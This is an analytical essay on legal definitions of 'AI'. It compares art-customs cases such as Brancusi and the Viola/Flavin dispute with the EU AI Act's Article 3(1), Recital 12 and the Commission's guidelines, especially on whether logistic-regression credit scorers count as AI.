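The photographer Edward Steichen, who owned the bird, appealed against the duty. Witnesses for Brancusi's side included the sculptor Jacob Epstein and the director of the Brooklyn Museum. When the court asked the critic Frank Crowninshield what made the object a bird, he answered that it suggested flight, grace and speed, and that the title didn't mean much. The government called two sculptors, who testified that it was neither sculpture nor art. The witnesses could all see the same object but disagreed about whether the word "sculpture" applied to it.

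In *C. Brancusi v. United States*, Judge Waite (1928) readily found that Brancusi was a professional sculptor and that the work was original and purely ornamental. He also held that it had to be a work of art, although Congress had dropped that phrase from the paragraph's heading in 1913. He admitted that the bird would have failed under earlier decisions. But since *Olivotti* a school of artists had been trying to portray abstract ideas, and he thought the court had to consider their existence and influence whether it sympathised with them or not. The bird was symmetrical and pleasing to look at, and people used it as they used the sculpture of the old masters, so he let it in duty-free.

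This is close to the procedure Weitz later described for the novel. Waite compared a new work with accepted ones, found enough similarities and extended the concept. The definition he set aside was not especially vague. Waite wrote that it took "rather a vivid imagination" to see any resemblance to a bird, so on a natural reading Smith's definition excluded the work. The definition failed because Smith had taken a dictionary's report of how people used "sculpture" and applied it as if Congress had enacted it, and the report went out of date when people began to use the word differently.

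Waite could drop the requirement because judges had invented it. If Congress had written "imitations of natural objects" into the statute, he would have had to find that a headless bronze imitated a bird, or else charge the 40% duty. He could apply the conditions that Congress did write without a theory of sculpture, by checking who had made the object and what it was for. Those conditions would probably have excluded Duchamp's urinal, though, because it was a factory-made article of utility.

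### Projectors and light fittings

The European Union's tariff has a much more open category, heading 9703, which covers "original sculptures and statuary, in any material". In a dispute over a Claes Oldenburg piece made mainly from cardboard and polystyrene, the European Court of Justice held that sculpture meant all three-dimensional artistic productions, whatever the technique or material. It also told officials to read the art headings liberally, so that those headings could cover new techniques.

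The London gallery Haunch of Venison relied on this when it imported six video installations by the American artist Bill Viola and sought a ruling on a Dan Flavin work made of fluorescent tubes. The British customs authority, HMRC, classified the Violas as image projectors and the Flavin as a light fitting, and claimed about £36,000 in duty on the Violas. Sculptures would have been free of duty and, in most circumstances, subject to value added tax of only 5%.

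*Haunch of Venison Partners Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (VAT & Duties Tribunals, 2008) records that, by the time of the hearing, HMRC had conceded that all the works were art once installed, and that the Flavin was a sculpture. HMRC still argued that they were not art when they came through customs in pieces. It wanted to tax them as the screen, DVD player, cables and remote control that officers saw. The tribunal called this absurd. European customs rules already treat an article that arrives disassembled as the finished article, and the Court of Justice had applied them to photocopiers that arrived as kits of 200 parts. HMRC feared that importers would declare anything to be art, but the tribunal pointed out that they would have to prove it.

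The Court of Justice's definition had ended arguments about materials, but the tribunal still had to decide whether a video can be three-dimensional. HMRC's barrister quoted dictionaries, as Smith had done in 1916, and argued that the work was only the flat image. The tribunal held that Viola had chosen the equipment as part of the work, including the tape that masked the manufacturer's logo on the screen, so the work was three-dimensional.

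Twenty months later the Commission reached the opposite result for the whole EU. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 731/2010* (2010) does not name the artists, but Mondaq's *The European Commission Says It's Not Art* matches the descriptions to Viola's *Hall of Whispers* and the same Flavin piece. The Commission classified the video installation as separate players, projectors, loudspeakers and discs, because the artist's modifications hadn't changed what each machine did. It classified the Flavin as wall lighting, because it considered the work of art to be the "light effect" and not the installation that produced it.

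That reasoning is hard to accept. One could equally classify an oil painting as canvas and pigment because the art lies in the visual effect. But the heading's wording doesn't rule out that reasoning, and two authorities that knew how the tubes worked classified them differently. Smith's narrow definition had given a predictable answer that became indefensible. The broader European definition could accommodate new art, but importers couldn't predict how officials would apply it.

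Software also comes in parts. The chatbot among the test systems consists of a model file, a program that runs it, and connections to things like an e-mail account. On their own, the program and the e-mail account are ordinary software. Anyone applying a definition of an "AI system" has to decide whether to apply it to each part or to the whole.

### What carries over to a statute

If Weitz is right that art has no true conditions to discover, and "AI" is a similar concept, then nobody will discover the true conditions for being AI either. Legislators can stipulate conditions instead. But they have to write them in ordinary words, and Waismann's point applies to those words, so judges, regulators or legislators will still have to decide whenever something comes up that the words don't clearly fit.

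The customs cases are limited evidence for this prediction. They show that unforeseen cases recur, but two disputes eighty years apart can't show that they are frequent, and much ordinary sculpture must have passed through customs without argument. Decisions also last, even without a perfect definition. The British tribunal remarked that by 2008 it no longer seemed surprising to call an abstract work a sculpture. A legal definition of AI will probably produce hard cases more often, because developers release new kinds of software quickly, but that is a guess about software and doesn't follow from Weitz's argument.

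Weitz's worry that closing the concept of art would stifle creativity applies poorly to legal definitions. The tariff made Brancusi's birds expensive to import but didn't stop him from making them. A legal definition of AI likewise needn't stop anyone from writing software, but it assigns duties, so developers have a reason to care where the boundary is. If the boundary fell between the two credit scorers, some lenders would replace the neural network with the regression. Legislators who want explainable decisions might welcome that, but they would be less pleased if a lender copied the network's judgements into a long table of fixed scores and described the table as ordinary software.

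Importers and companies that use AI also have different incentives. Importers took their cases to court because they saved money if a thing counted as sculpture. A company usually saves money if its system doesn't count as AI, so it has no reason to draw attention to a doubtful case. Someone who is refused a loan may never learn what kind of program was used. Difficult cases about AI may therefore stay hidden, which makes the number of court cases a poor measure of how well a definition works.

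Legislators also lack Weitz's reason for valuing openness. People enjoy being surprised by art, and it matters little if critics take thirty years to agree about a novel. The philosophy of art has no equivalent of Holmes's demand for fair warning, but businesses need to know in advance whether a law covers them.

### Is "AI" an open concept?

Before most of today's AI laws existed, P. M. Krafft, Meg Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and reviewed published policy documents to compare how researchers and policymakers understood the term "AI" (*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, 2020). Researchers favoured definitions based on technical function, while policymakers tended to compare systems with human thinking and behaviour. Krafft and colleagues pointed out that the human comparison suited hypothetical future systems better than technology already in use, and they worried that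 regulators would neglect the harms existing systems were causing.

The comparison with humans no longer dominates. In Weitzel's 2025 collection, autonomy or decision-making is a much more common element than resemblance to human intelligence, though he sorted his documents differently, so the two studies can't be combined to show a trend. A definition based on human abilities looked futuristic in 2020 but clearly covers today's chatbots. It may still miss credit-scoring systems, so the worry about neglecting simpler systems remains reasonable.

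The history of individual cases is better evidence that a concept is open than disagreement between two groups, because each group might be using its own closed concept under the same name. In the 1980s programmers called expert systems AI, and when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, many people saw it as a landmark for the field. Some would now call both ordinary software. Computer scientists speak of the "AI effect", in which people stop calling a technique AI once it works reliably and becomes familiar.

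"AI" is open in Weitz's sense, since people must keep deciding whether new systems count, but the word also stops covering systems it once covered. This seldom happens with art. Critics who extended the word "novel" to strange new books didn't stop calling *Clarissa* one. A law that relied on everyday usage would gradually stop covering older systems as people got used to them. A patient misdiagnosed by an expert system would be no better off just because people had stopped calling it AI. This is a strong reason for legislators to stipulate a meaning, and for judges not to fill gaps from a dictionary as Smith did.

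### A new name with the old definition

The United States government recently changed its term for AI but kept the legal definition. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, explains that agencies must use the new name in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever meets the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which refers to predictions, recommendations and decisions, so a chess program that counts as AI under the Act also counts as Super Intelligence under the order.

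This is fine as a stipulation, since a legislature or a president could call the same class of systems anything. But the administration also defends the name as a description. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Trump called it "a much more accurate term", and the order contains the argument that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when "artificial intelligence" came into use. It is a worse description than the old name. Giella notes that "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, whereas the statutory definition can cover a simple credit scorer. The new name resembles what Weitz called an honorific definition, because "super" praises the technology without helping anyone tell which systems belong to the class.

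So far the effects have mostly been on wording. Giella found that the State Department and the Department of Energy were using both names, and that the governor of California had ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

The change of name could still lead to a change in the definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser sixty days to draft a legal definition, and Wiley adds that the proposal is to include possible changes to the existing definition of AI. If the drafters took the name literally and limited the law to systems that outperform people across most fields, both credit scorers would fall outside it. Federal programmes for AI research and technical standards might then cover far fewer systems.

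## The European definition: conditions that must all be met

Under the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a system must make predictions, recommendations or decisions to count as AI. The EU's definition, in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, mentions the same outputs but also requires that the system "infers" how to generate them. The European Commission divides this one-sentence definition into seven elements.

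| Element | Wording in Article 3(1) | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "a machine-based system" | People working without computers |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Equipment that people control by hand throughout |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Almost nothing |
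| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Depends on what "infers" means |
| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Almost nothing |
| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Almost nothing |

### Six elements that do little work

All software runs on machines, so "machine-based" excludes hardly anything. The European Commission reads "machine" widely enough to include quantum computers and even biological systems that can compute.

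The Commission calls autonomy a necessary condition but requires little of it. Recital 12, the introductory paragraph that explains the definition, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence" from human involvement. For the Commission, a system has enough autonomy even if a person types in all the inputs, as long as it works out an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. A pocket calculator might meet that standard, since someone who types in 17 × 24 doesn't specify the answer, 408.

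Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning while people use it. The definition says only that a system "may" have this ability, so systems without it can also qualify. A credit-scoring network whose weights stay fixed after release is still an AI system. *What is AI?*, a post on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains that regulators care about adaptiveness because a safety check at release may no longer hold if the system changes afterwards. That is a good reason to impose extra duties on adaptive systems, but it doesn't help decide which systems are AI.

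An objective can be explicit, like a score that the program is designed to maximise, or implicit. The OECD gives the example of a driving system with a rule that it must stop at a red light. The aim of obeying the law or avoiding accidents isn't written in the code, but it still counts as an objective. Any program that somebody wrote for a reason has an implicit objective in this sense.

The words "such as" make the listed outputs examples only, and "content" would be broad even in a complete list. Boone (2023), in *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act*, asked what meaningful set of systems such a list would exclude. Outputs must also be able to influence an environment, but a number on a screen meets this condition as soon as someone acts on it.

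With a letter for each element in the order of the table (M for machine, A for autonomy, D for adaptiveness, O for objectives, I for inference, G for generated outputs and E for effect on an environment), the definition has this form:

AI ⇔ M ∧ A ∧ (D ∨ ¬D) ∧ O ∧ I ∧ G ∧ E

Here ⇔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". In Weitz's terms this is a closed concept, because each condition is necessary and together they are sufficient. DeWitt Parker's three-part definition of art had the same structure, which is useful only if each condition excludes something that the others let in. In the European definition, (D ∨ ¬D) is true of everything, so logic alone removes it. M, O, G and E are true of practically all the software that people use, so in practice they drop out too, which leaves

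AI ≈ A ∧ I.

Even the autonomy condition (A) adds little, because the Commission holds that the capacity to infer is key to making a system autonomous. If every system that infers is also autonomous, the seven-element definition reduces to whether a system infers.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines also advise against applying the definition "mechanically". This advice makes more sense if checking a condition takes judgement, as checking whether a system infers certainly does. The advice would otherwise be strange, because a list of necessary and sufficient conditions should leave nothing to assess once each has been checked.

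### Inferring an output and inferring a method

Engineers usually use "inference" to mean a finished system producing an output from an input, as when a lender's software takes an applicant's details and returns a 20% chance of default. On this "use reading", nearly every program infers. On the "building reading", inference is the earlier step in which software works out the method for producing outputs, for instance by fitting the weights of the credit formula to past loans. Recital 12 includes both, describing inference as the process of obtaining outputs and as a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data".

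The use reading is too broad to distinguish AI from other software. The Commission says its understanding is compatible with an international technical standard that defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions, where a premise can be a fact or a rule. Under that definition, a program that calculates a tax bill from someone's income and the tax rates is making an inference.

The words "how to" favour the building reading. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) base their account on these words in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, a guide by computer scientists and lawyers. On their account, a compiler, which translates code into instructions that a computer can run, is not AI however complicated it is, because it doesn't infer how to decide its outputs. A program that decides asylum cases by a method it learned from data is AI, but one that applies rules people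 wrote is not. They would also count a logic-based program as AI if it first inferred a way of deciding a case and then applied it, but they doubt that such programs exist, and the logicians they informally asked didn't support the idea either.

Limiting inference to the building stage would exclude nearly all knowledge-based systems, although Recital 12 lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches, along with machine learning, among the techniques that enable inference "while building" a system. Knowledge-based systems infer from knowledge that people have encoded. The medical expert system, for example, does its reasoning after it is built, when a patient's symptoms arrive. Counting this reasoning as inference would include such systems, but then, as Hermanns and colleagues point out, one could argue that every program infers, since all code represents its task in symbols.

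The official explanations don't settle whether the phrase refers only to the building phase. The OECD, whose own definition contains the same phrase, says it "also" refers to that phase. The Commission omits "also" in one paragraph, but two paragraphs later says inference should be understood broadly, as "encompassing" the building phase.

Specialists disagree about whether "infers" applies even to famous systems. In a 2026 collection by Custis, Walker and colleagues for the policy organisation Aspen Digital, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell argues that the chess computer Deep Blue can't be said to infer in either the everyday or the technical sense. The OECD post, however, attributes Deep Blue's good moves to its "prodigious ability to reason" about how the game might continue. Mitchell also objects that the definition includes traditional weather forecasting, which calculates tomorrow's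 weather from sensor readings and the equations of physics. Her two objections need different readings of "infers", because if calculating rain from air pressure is inference, so is calculating a move from a chess position. But her main complaint is that the word is unclear, and this inconsistency tends to support it.

### The limits in Recital 12

The European Commission's *Recital 12* page gives two limits on what counts as AI. Inference must go beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", where "natural persons" means human beings, as opposed to companies.

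Neither limit appears in Article 3(1). A recital guides interpretation but isn't binding on its own, so both limits have to be read as explanations of the word "infers".

The requirement to go beyond basic data processing helps identify systems that learn, because one can usually check whether software adjusted a system's parameters to fit data. It helps much less in identifying systems that reason, because "reasoning" is at least as hard to apply as "infers".

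The recital's limit on human rules conflicts with its list of techniques, and Data Protection Report calls the recital contradictory. People write an expert system's rules, which is a reason to exclude it, but those rules are also encoded knowledge, which is a reason to include it. One could try to separate rules that fix every step from knowledge that a general reasoning program combines. The programmer of a tax calculator decides the order of the steps, while a medical expert system selects which rules to chain together for each patient. But programmers could rewrite a small expert system as a fixed sequence of if-then steps that gives the same diagnoses, so the legal answer would depend on how they organised the code.

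Hermanns and colleagues think the Act leaves out traditional rule-based systems, even complex ones in high-risk uses, with a possible exception for expert systems that draw elaborate inferences from a large body of knowledge. The legal scholar Krönke, whose view they report, would include complex rule-based systems because they can be as opaque as other AI.

### Where the wording came from

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a definition in 2019 as part of a recommendation. Congress used most of its wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, but left out a sentence about varying levels of autonomy. The OECD's definition did not require inference, so it was very broad, but this did little harm because the recommendation was not legally binding.

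Boone quotes the successive European drafts. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered software developed with any technique on an attached list. In November 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, replaced this with a system that "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Council wanted to distinguish AI from "more classical software systems". Its draft also contained the sentence about rules that natural persons define. In June 2023 the European Parliament went back to a text close to the OECD's. Parliament's version did not mention inference but included the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives".

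The OECD's member countries then revised their definition in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum the following March. The revision replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones, added "content" to the list of outputs, put "such as" before that list, changed "influencing" to "can influence" and added adaptiveness. These changes either widened the definition or left its scope alone. The only change that could narrow it was the new requirement that a system infer how to generate its outputs.

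Boone noticed that the main changes echoed one or another of the EU's drafts, and the final AI Act in turn followed the OECD's new wording closely. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two-way borrowing. The team screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and reviewed more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found that most regulatory and standards definitions derive from the OECD's work, which drew on a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They wrongly list "machine-based system" and "varying levels of autonomy" among the additions in the revised text, although both were already in the 2019 version.

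Many laws define AI similarly because their drafters copied the same text, so their agreement doesn't show that legislators have discovered what AI is. Sun and colleagues also remark that "open-textured" definitions suit a non-binding document but take on a different significance in binding law. The OECD post similarly warns that people who apply the definition in a specific context may need additional criteria to narrow it. The EU did add criteria, but only in a recital. The Council's draft had named the relevant approaches in the definition itself, beside the word "infers", whereas the final Act names them only in Recital 12.

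The European Union amended many parts of the Act in 2026 but left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged, as the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of "safety component" because it didn't make clear enough to companies which systems were high-risk, and added definitions of small and mid-sized companies. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the text from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risks.

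### The seven test systems

With only Article 3(1) and Recital 12 to go on, the test systems come out as follows.

| System | Did software derive its method? | Did people alone define its rules? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits spreadsheet | No | Yes | Not AI |
| Expert system | No, but it reasons from encoded knowledge | Yes | Probably AI, but disputable |
| Chess program | No, but it searches for good moves | Yes | Unclear |
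| Credit scorer, logistic regression | Yes, from past loans | No | AI |
| Credit scorer, neural network | Yes, from past loans | No | AI |
| Tax calculator | A separate AI model wrote the code | Disputable | Unclear |
| Chatbot | Yes, from text | No | AI |

Both credit scorers count as AI systems under the definition, which is the right result if the law aims to protect loan applicants. Fitting a formula's weights to past loans is learning in a plain sense, though a lender might say that a one-line formula is only basic data processing. The OECD also states that its version of the definition covers both simple and complex systems. The Commission's guidelines point to a different answer for logistic regression, for reasons that go beyond the text of the definition.

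The chatbot that can send e-mails and the one-line credit formula have the same status under the definition, because a system either infers or doesn't. Legislators used the Act's later categories to separate harmless systems from dangerous ones.

For the chess program, the board and the legal moves look like what Recital 12 calls a "symbolic representation of the task to be solved", and looking ahead through possible moves is arguably reasoning. But people wrote both the search procedure and the scoring function. Classifying the program as AI would have little legal effect, because the companies that make or use it would have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, as Article 4 of the Act requires at every level of risk, but the heavier duties wouldn't apply.

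The spreadsheet matters more. It is clearly outside the definition, yet losing a benefit because of a faulty formula is as bad for a person as losing it because of a faulty model. One defence of the exclusion is that any official can open the spreadsheet and read the formulas, whereas the Act's duties of documentation and oversight are mostly useful for systems that people can't easily inspect. This is persuasive for a page of formulas, but much less so for a workbook that staff have been altering for fifteen years.

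Hermanns and colleagues expect that many programmers won't have to deal with these problems, because most of the systems in question learn from data and are plainly AI. They are probably right, but the exceptions include systems with serious consequences, such as their example of a program that decides asylum cases using rules written by people.

### Rules that no person wrote

Article 3(1) doesn't settle whether the hypothetical tax calculator is an AI system. The finished calculator doesn't infer a method, but neither does the finished logistic regression, because the lender's software fitted its weights beforehand. That earlier fitting can still make the logistic regression an AI system, because the Commission holds that the seven elements need not all be present during both development and use. By the same reasoning, the coding model's earlier work might make the calculator an AI system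 too.

Although no person wrote its code, the calculator would still have to infer to count as an AI system. Recital 12 excludes systems whose rules were defined solely by people, but it doesn't follow that every other system is included.

Writing a rule is also different from defining it. Legislators defined the tax rates and thresholds, and the coding model only translated them into code. Similarly, a compiler produces machine instructions that no person wrote, but nobody concludes that it defined the program's rules. On this view the tax calculator is ordinary software, which seems the more sensible result.

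Suppose instead that a tax office asks a coding model for a program that picks out suspicious tax returns, and gives it no criteria. The model writes a rule that flags anyone who claims more than 12% of their income as charitable gifts. The program is as simple and readable as the calculator, but no person chose the 12%. It came from a model that had learned from data, as the credit scorer's weights did, so the case for calling the program AI is much stronger. In other programs, people will supply some of the rules and a model will supply the rest. It is unclear from the words "defined solely" how much a model may add, or whether a programmer who reads and approves its rule has thereby defined it.

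Hermanns and colleagues come close to this problem. They count a learned asylum system as AI if its method is learned from data rather than "directly given in a relevant sense". If a coding model made up the rules for asylum cases, neither description would fit well, because no person gave the rules and no software derived them from past asylum decisions.

The Council released its draft of the sentence on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The drafters were probably thinking of a simple contrast between programming and machine learning. Programmers now routinely have AI models write code for them. If courts take "solely" literally, the exclusion will therefore cover less ordinary software each year without anyone amending it, which is open texture in Waismann's sense. A spreadsheet used to decide on benefits could become a high-risk system because a model wrote its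 formulas, while an identical one that a clerk typed would stay outside the Act.

### Designing a system to fall outside

Some companies may deliberately try to fall outside the definition. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines "avoision", its term for conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. One precedent it gives is seed producers' response to EU regulation of genetically modified organisms. They used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that were technically not "genetically modified". For AI, the motive would be to avoid compliance costs, which the paper cites estimates could reach €400,000 for some systems. Its AI examples are hypotheses, and it notes that there was little documentation of firms doing this under the AI Act at the time of writing.

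They suggest that a firm might add a person at the end of the process and argue that its system no longer runs entirely on machines or has any real autonomy. This argument looks weak because Article 3(1) lists "recommendations" among the outputs. A person can ignore a recommendation, so the definition already covers systems that only advise.

A firm might also combine a learned model with conventional software and claim the recital's exclusion for human rules. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI washing". The word "solely" weakens the claim, because a system that still depends on a learned model doesn't run on human rules alone, however much ordinary code surrounds the model.

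A product that no longer contains a model is harder to classify. If a lender copies its neural network's judgements into a long table of fixed scores, the resulting program only looks up numbers, and nothing in it infers. To see that the table belongs with the network, a regulator has to ask what determined the scores, just as one has to ask who chose the 12% in the tax office's rule. The answer is in the lender's development records. But the Act requires detailed technical documentation only for high-risk AI systems, so a lender that regards its table as ordinary software has no duty under the Act to keep the records that would show otherwise.

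## Exclusion by example: the Commission's guidelines and logistic regression

Under the wording of Article 3(1) and Recital 12, both credit scorers are AI systems, because software calculated their weights from past loans. But the European Commission's guidelines on the definition place four groups of software outside it, even though some of that software can infer, and the examples include logistic regression, the method behind the simpler scorer. The Commission published the guidelines as an approved draft in February 2025 and adopted them on 29 July 2025 as document C(2025) 5053. They are not legally binding, but banks and insurers have planned around them.

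### Four groups outside the definition

The European Commission writes that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" but have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output on their own. It says such systems "may" include four groups.

The first group is software for improving mathematical optimisation, which means finding the best option, such as the cheapest route. One example is a weather program that uses machine learning to estimate what happens inside clouds, because calculating it from physics takes too long. Another is a satellite network that predicts traffic to share out bandwidth.

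The second group, basic data processing, covers software that follows explicit instructions with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples include database searches, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards. A program that checks whether an opinion poll is statistically significant also belongs in this group, because it only presents data.

The third group is classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb that find a good enough answer when an exact one is impractical. The Commission's example is a chess program. The fourth group is simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast, or telling customers how long a complaint will take based on the average time past complaints took.

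Most of these examples are easy to accept, since people don't need protection from software that calculates an average temperature. But the Commission's reasons for excluding them are harder to accept, because companies have to apply those reasons to software the Commission didn't mention.

### Reasons that pull apart

The European Commission excludes basic data processing and heuristics because of their method, since people wrote the rules and the software learned nothing. It judges simple prediction by performance. It admits that such systems may technically use machine learning, but excludes them if a "basic statistical learning rule" could perform as well. For optimisation it gives two more reasons, purpose and age. The software only makes another calculation faster, and its long and established use "could be" a sign that it does nothing beyond basic data processing.

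Two of these reasons already conflict in the weather program. One part of it learned from data to estimate cloud behaviour, so it is AI by its method but not by its purpose.

Age conflicts with method even more often. The Commission's own examples of AI include spam filters and fraud detection trained on labelled transactions, which companies have used since the 1990s, and early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which go back to the 1970s. If long use counted for much, all three would be outside the definition. A test based on age could also change a system's legal status without any change in its software. A neural credit scorer that is an AI system today could stop being one in 2045 because lenders had got used to it, which would build the AI effect into the law.

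Performance is the most difficult reason to apply. Suppose a lender trains a neural network so carelessly that it predicts defaults no better than a simple rule would. Taken literally, the guidelines put this network outside the Act, while a competitor whose network works well has to meet the high-risk duties. Classifying either network would require building the simple rule and comparing its predictions with the network's, and the result might change with next year's loans. The Commission may have meant something much narrower, since most of its examples are averages that analysts use as a baseline to see whether a more advanced model adds anything. Excluding those baselines does no harm, but the paragraph in the guidelines covers far more because it begins with "All machine-based systems".

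### Chess and medical diagnosis

The excluded chess program uses a method called minimax. For each possible move, it assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and it picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. It can't look ahead to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and scores the position with a hand-written function, for example nine points for a queen and five for a rook. The European Commission stresses that such a program needs no prior learning from data.

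But the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that count as AI, and it explains that these techniques work from knowledge people have encoded instead of from data. Minimax is a search method, and the scoring function encodes what people know about chess. The reason for excluding the chess program would therefore exclude the entire category. The Commission names search methods as a separate approach, next to expert systems, which counts against reading "search" as only the step in which an expert system looks for a relevant rule. That narrower reading does fit another passage, which mentions searching as one operation among several.

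This contradiction hardly matters for chess, but it could matter for a program that assigns work to employees using the same kind of search and hand-written scores, because the Act lists the management of workers among its high-risk areas.

Medical expert systems present a milder problem. The Commission calls early ones a "prominent example" of AI, but later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", which can't handle as much complexity as a self-driving car. Both statements can be true, since the second covers only "certain" systems. But the Commission doesn't explain how to tell the two kinds apart, and if complexity is the test, the early systems would be among the least likely to pass.

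The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) lists classical expert systems in health insurance as ordinary software, because they apply predefined rules and always give the same result for the same case. The early diagnostic systems that the Commission calls AI work in much the same way.

### How logistic regression learns

Whether logistic regression goes beyond basic data processing is easier to judge with some numbers, all invented here. A lender has records of 200 finished loans. Of 100 borrowers who had never missed a payment before, 5 defaulted. Of 100 who had missed one, 20 defaulted. Let x be 1 for a borrower with a missed payment and 0 for the others. The lender's software looks for the weights that make these records most probable, and finds

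b₀ ≈ −2.94 and b₁ ≈ 1.56.

With these weights, the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x)) gives a 5% chance of default when x is 0 and 20% when x is 1. A clerk could have got the same two figures by counting, so "basic data processing" is a fair description of a model that uses one yes-or-no fact.

Lenders use many more facts than that. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 kinds of applicant, and a lender with a few thousand old loans would have no examples of many of them, so counting doesn't work for them. Logistic regression avoids this problem by assuming that each fact adds a fixed amount to the sum, whatever the other facts are. The software starts with a guess at the weights, compares the predictions with the records, adjusts the weights and repeats until the predictions stop improving. The finished formula can score applicants with combinations of facts the lender has never seen.

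Training a model on loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted" fits the European Commission's description of supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples and generalises to new ones. The Commission's example is a filter trained on e-mails that people have marked as spam or not spam.

A fuller formula starts at −2.9, adds 1.6 for a missed payment and 0.9 for debts above half a year's income, and subtracts 0.7 for anyone who has been a customer for more than five years. A new customer with heavy debts and no missed payments gets −2.9 + 0.9 = −2.0, which is a 12% chance of default. The lender refuses anyone above 15%, so she gets her loan. A year later the lender refits the formula to more recent loans, and the weight for heavy debts rises to 1.3. Her sum is now −1.6 and her chance of default 17%, so the lender would refuse her, although nothing about her has changed.

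Both sides of the dispute can use this example. The lender can tell her which weight changed and by how much, which would be far harder with a neural network. But the decision changed because software derived a new weight of 1.3 from new data, without any person choosing it.

### Two readings of paragraph 42

Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate well-established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". On a wide reading, regression is an excluded method, whatever its use. On a narrow reading, the paragraph excludes regression only where it helps with an optimisation problem, as the machine-learning model does in the weather program.

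The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) defends the narrow reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a response published within days of the draft. The paragraph's heading concerns systems for improving optimisation. Paragraph 45 contrasts changes that make a system compute better with changes to its "decision making models", and ICCL argues that a regression that decides who receives public benefits involves the second kind. A credit scorer is in the same position, because it produces the prediction the lender acts on rather than speeding up another calculation.

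The next sentence of paragraph 42 favours the wide reading. In it, the European Commission explains that "those models" can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing, and mentions their many years of use. Machine-learning aids for weather simulation are fairly recent but regression is old, so the remark makes most sense if the Commission wanted to exclude regression itself.

Calling regression an optimisation method is also imprecise. Regression is a type of model, and optimisation is how software finds its weights. Software also finds a neural network's weights by optimisation, so the label doesn't distinguish the two credit scorers.

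Most people in finance and financial law have taken the wide reading. Data Protection Report said the exclusion could be "hugely impactful", because lenders and insurers commonly use these methods to score credit and to assess life and health insurance risks. The wide reading is a slightly more natural interpretation of the sentence, but a weaker interpretation of the Act. ICCL points out that under Recital 12 a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables any one of learning, reasoning or modelling. Fitting weights to labelled loans is learning by the Commission's description, and the result is a model.

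Disagreement inside the Commission may explain the awkward drafting. On 5 February 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported for the news service MLex that a dispute between departments over whether the Act should cover logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. The Commission published them the next day, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that they excluded regression, as the banks in particular had asked. A late compromise would explain a sentence that each side can read in its own favour, though neither report describes the text as a compromise. The version the Commission adopted in July still contains the passages on age and performance that ICCL attacked in February.

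### The case for leaving regression out

The financial industry had been making its case since before the Act existed. In January 2024 the EBF and its partners cited an earlier view of the European Central Bank about creditworthiness models that use regression or decision trees on their own, under human supervision. The industry's arguments have changed little since. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says that models like logistic regression are deterministic and interpretable and don't evolve after deployment. The Association of German Banks' *What does Europe need to become a global AI leader?* concedes that regression has "a very limited capacity to 'learn'", but adds that it involves no black box and therefore none of the risks behind the Act.

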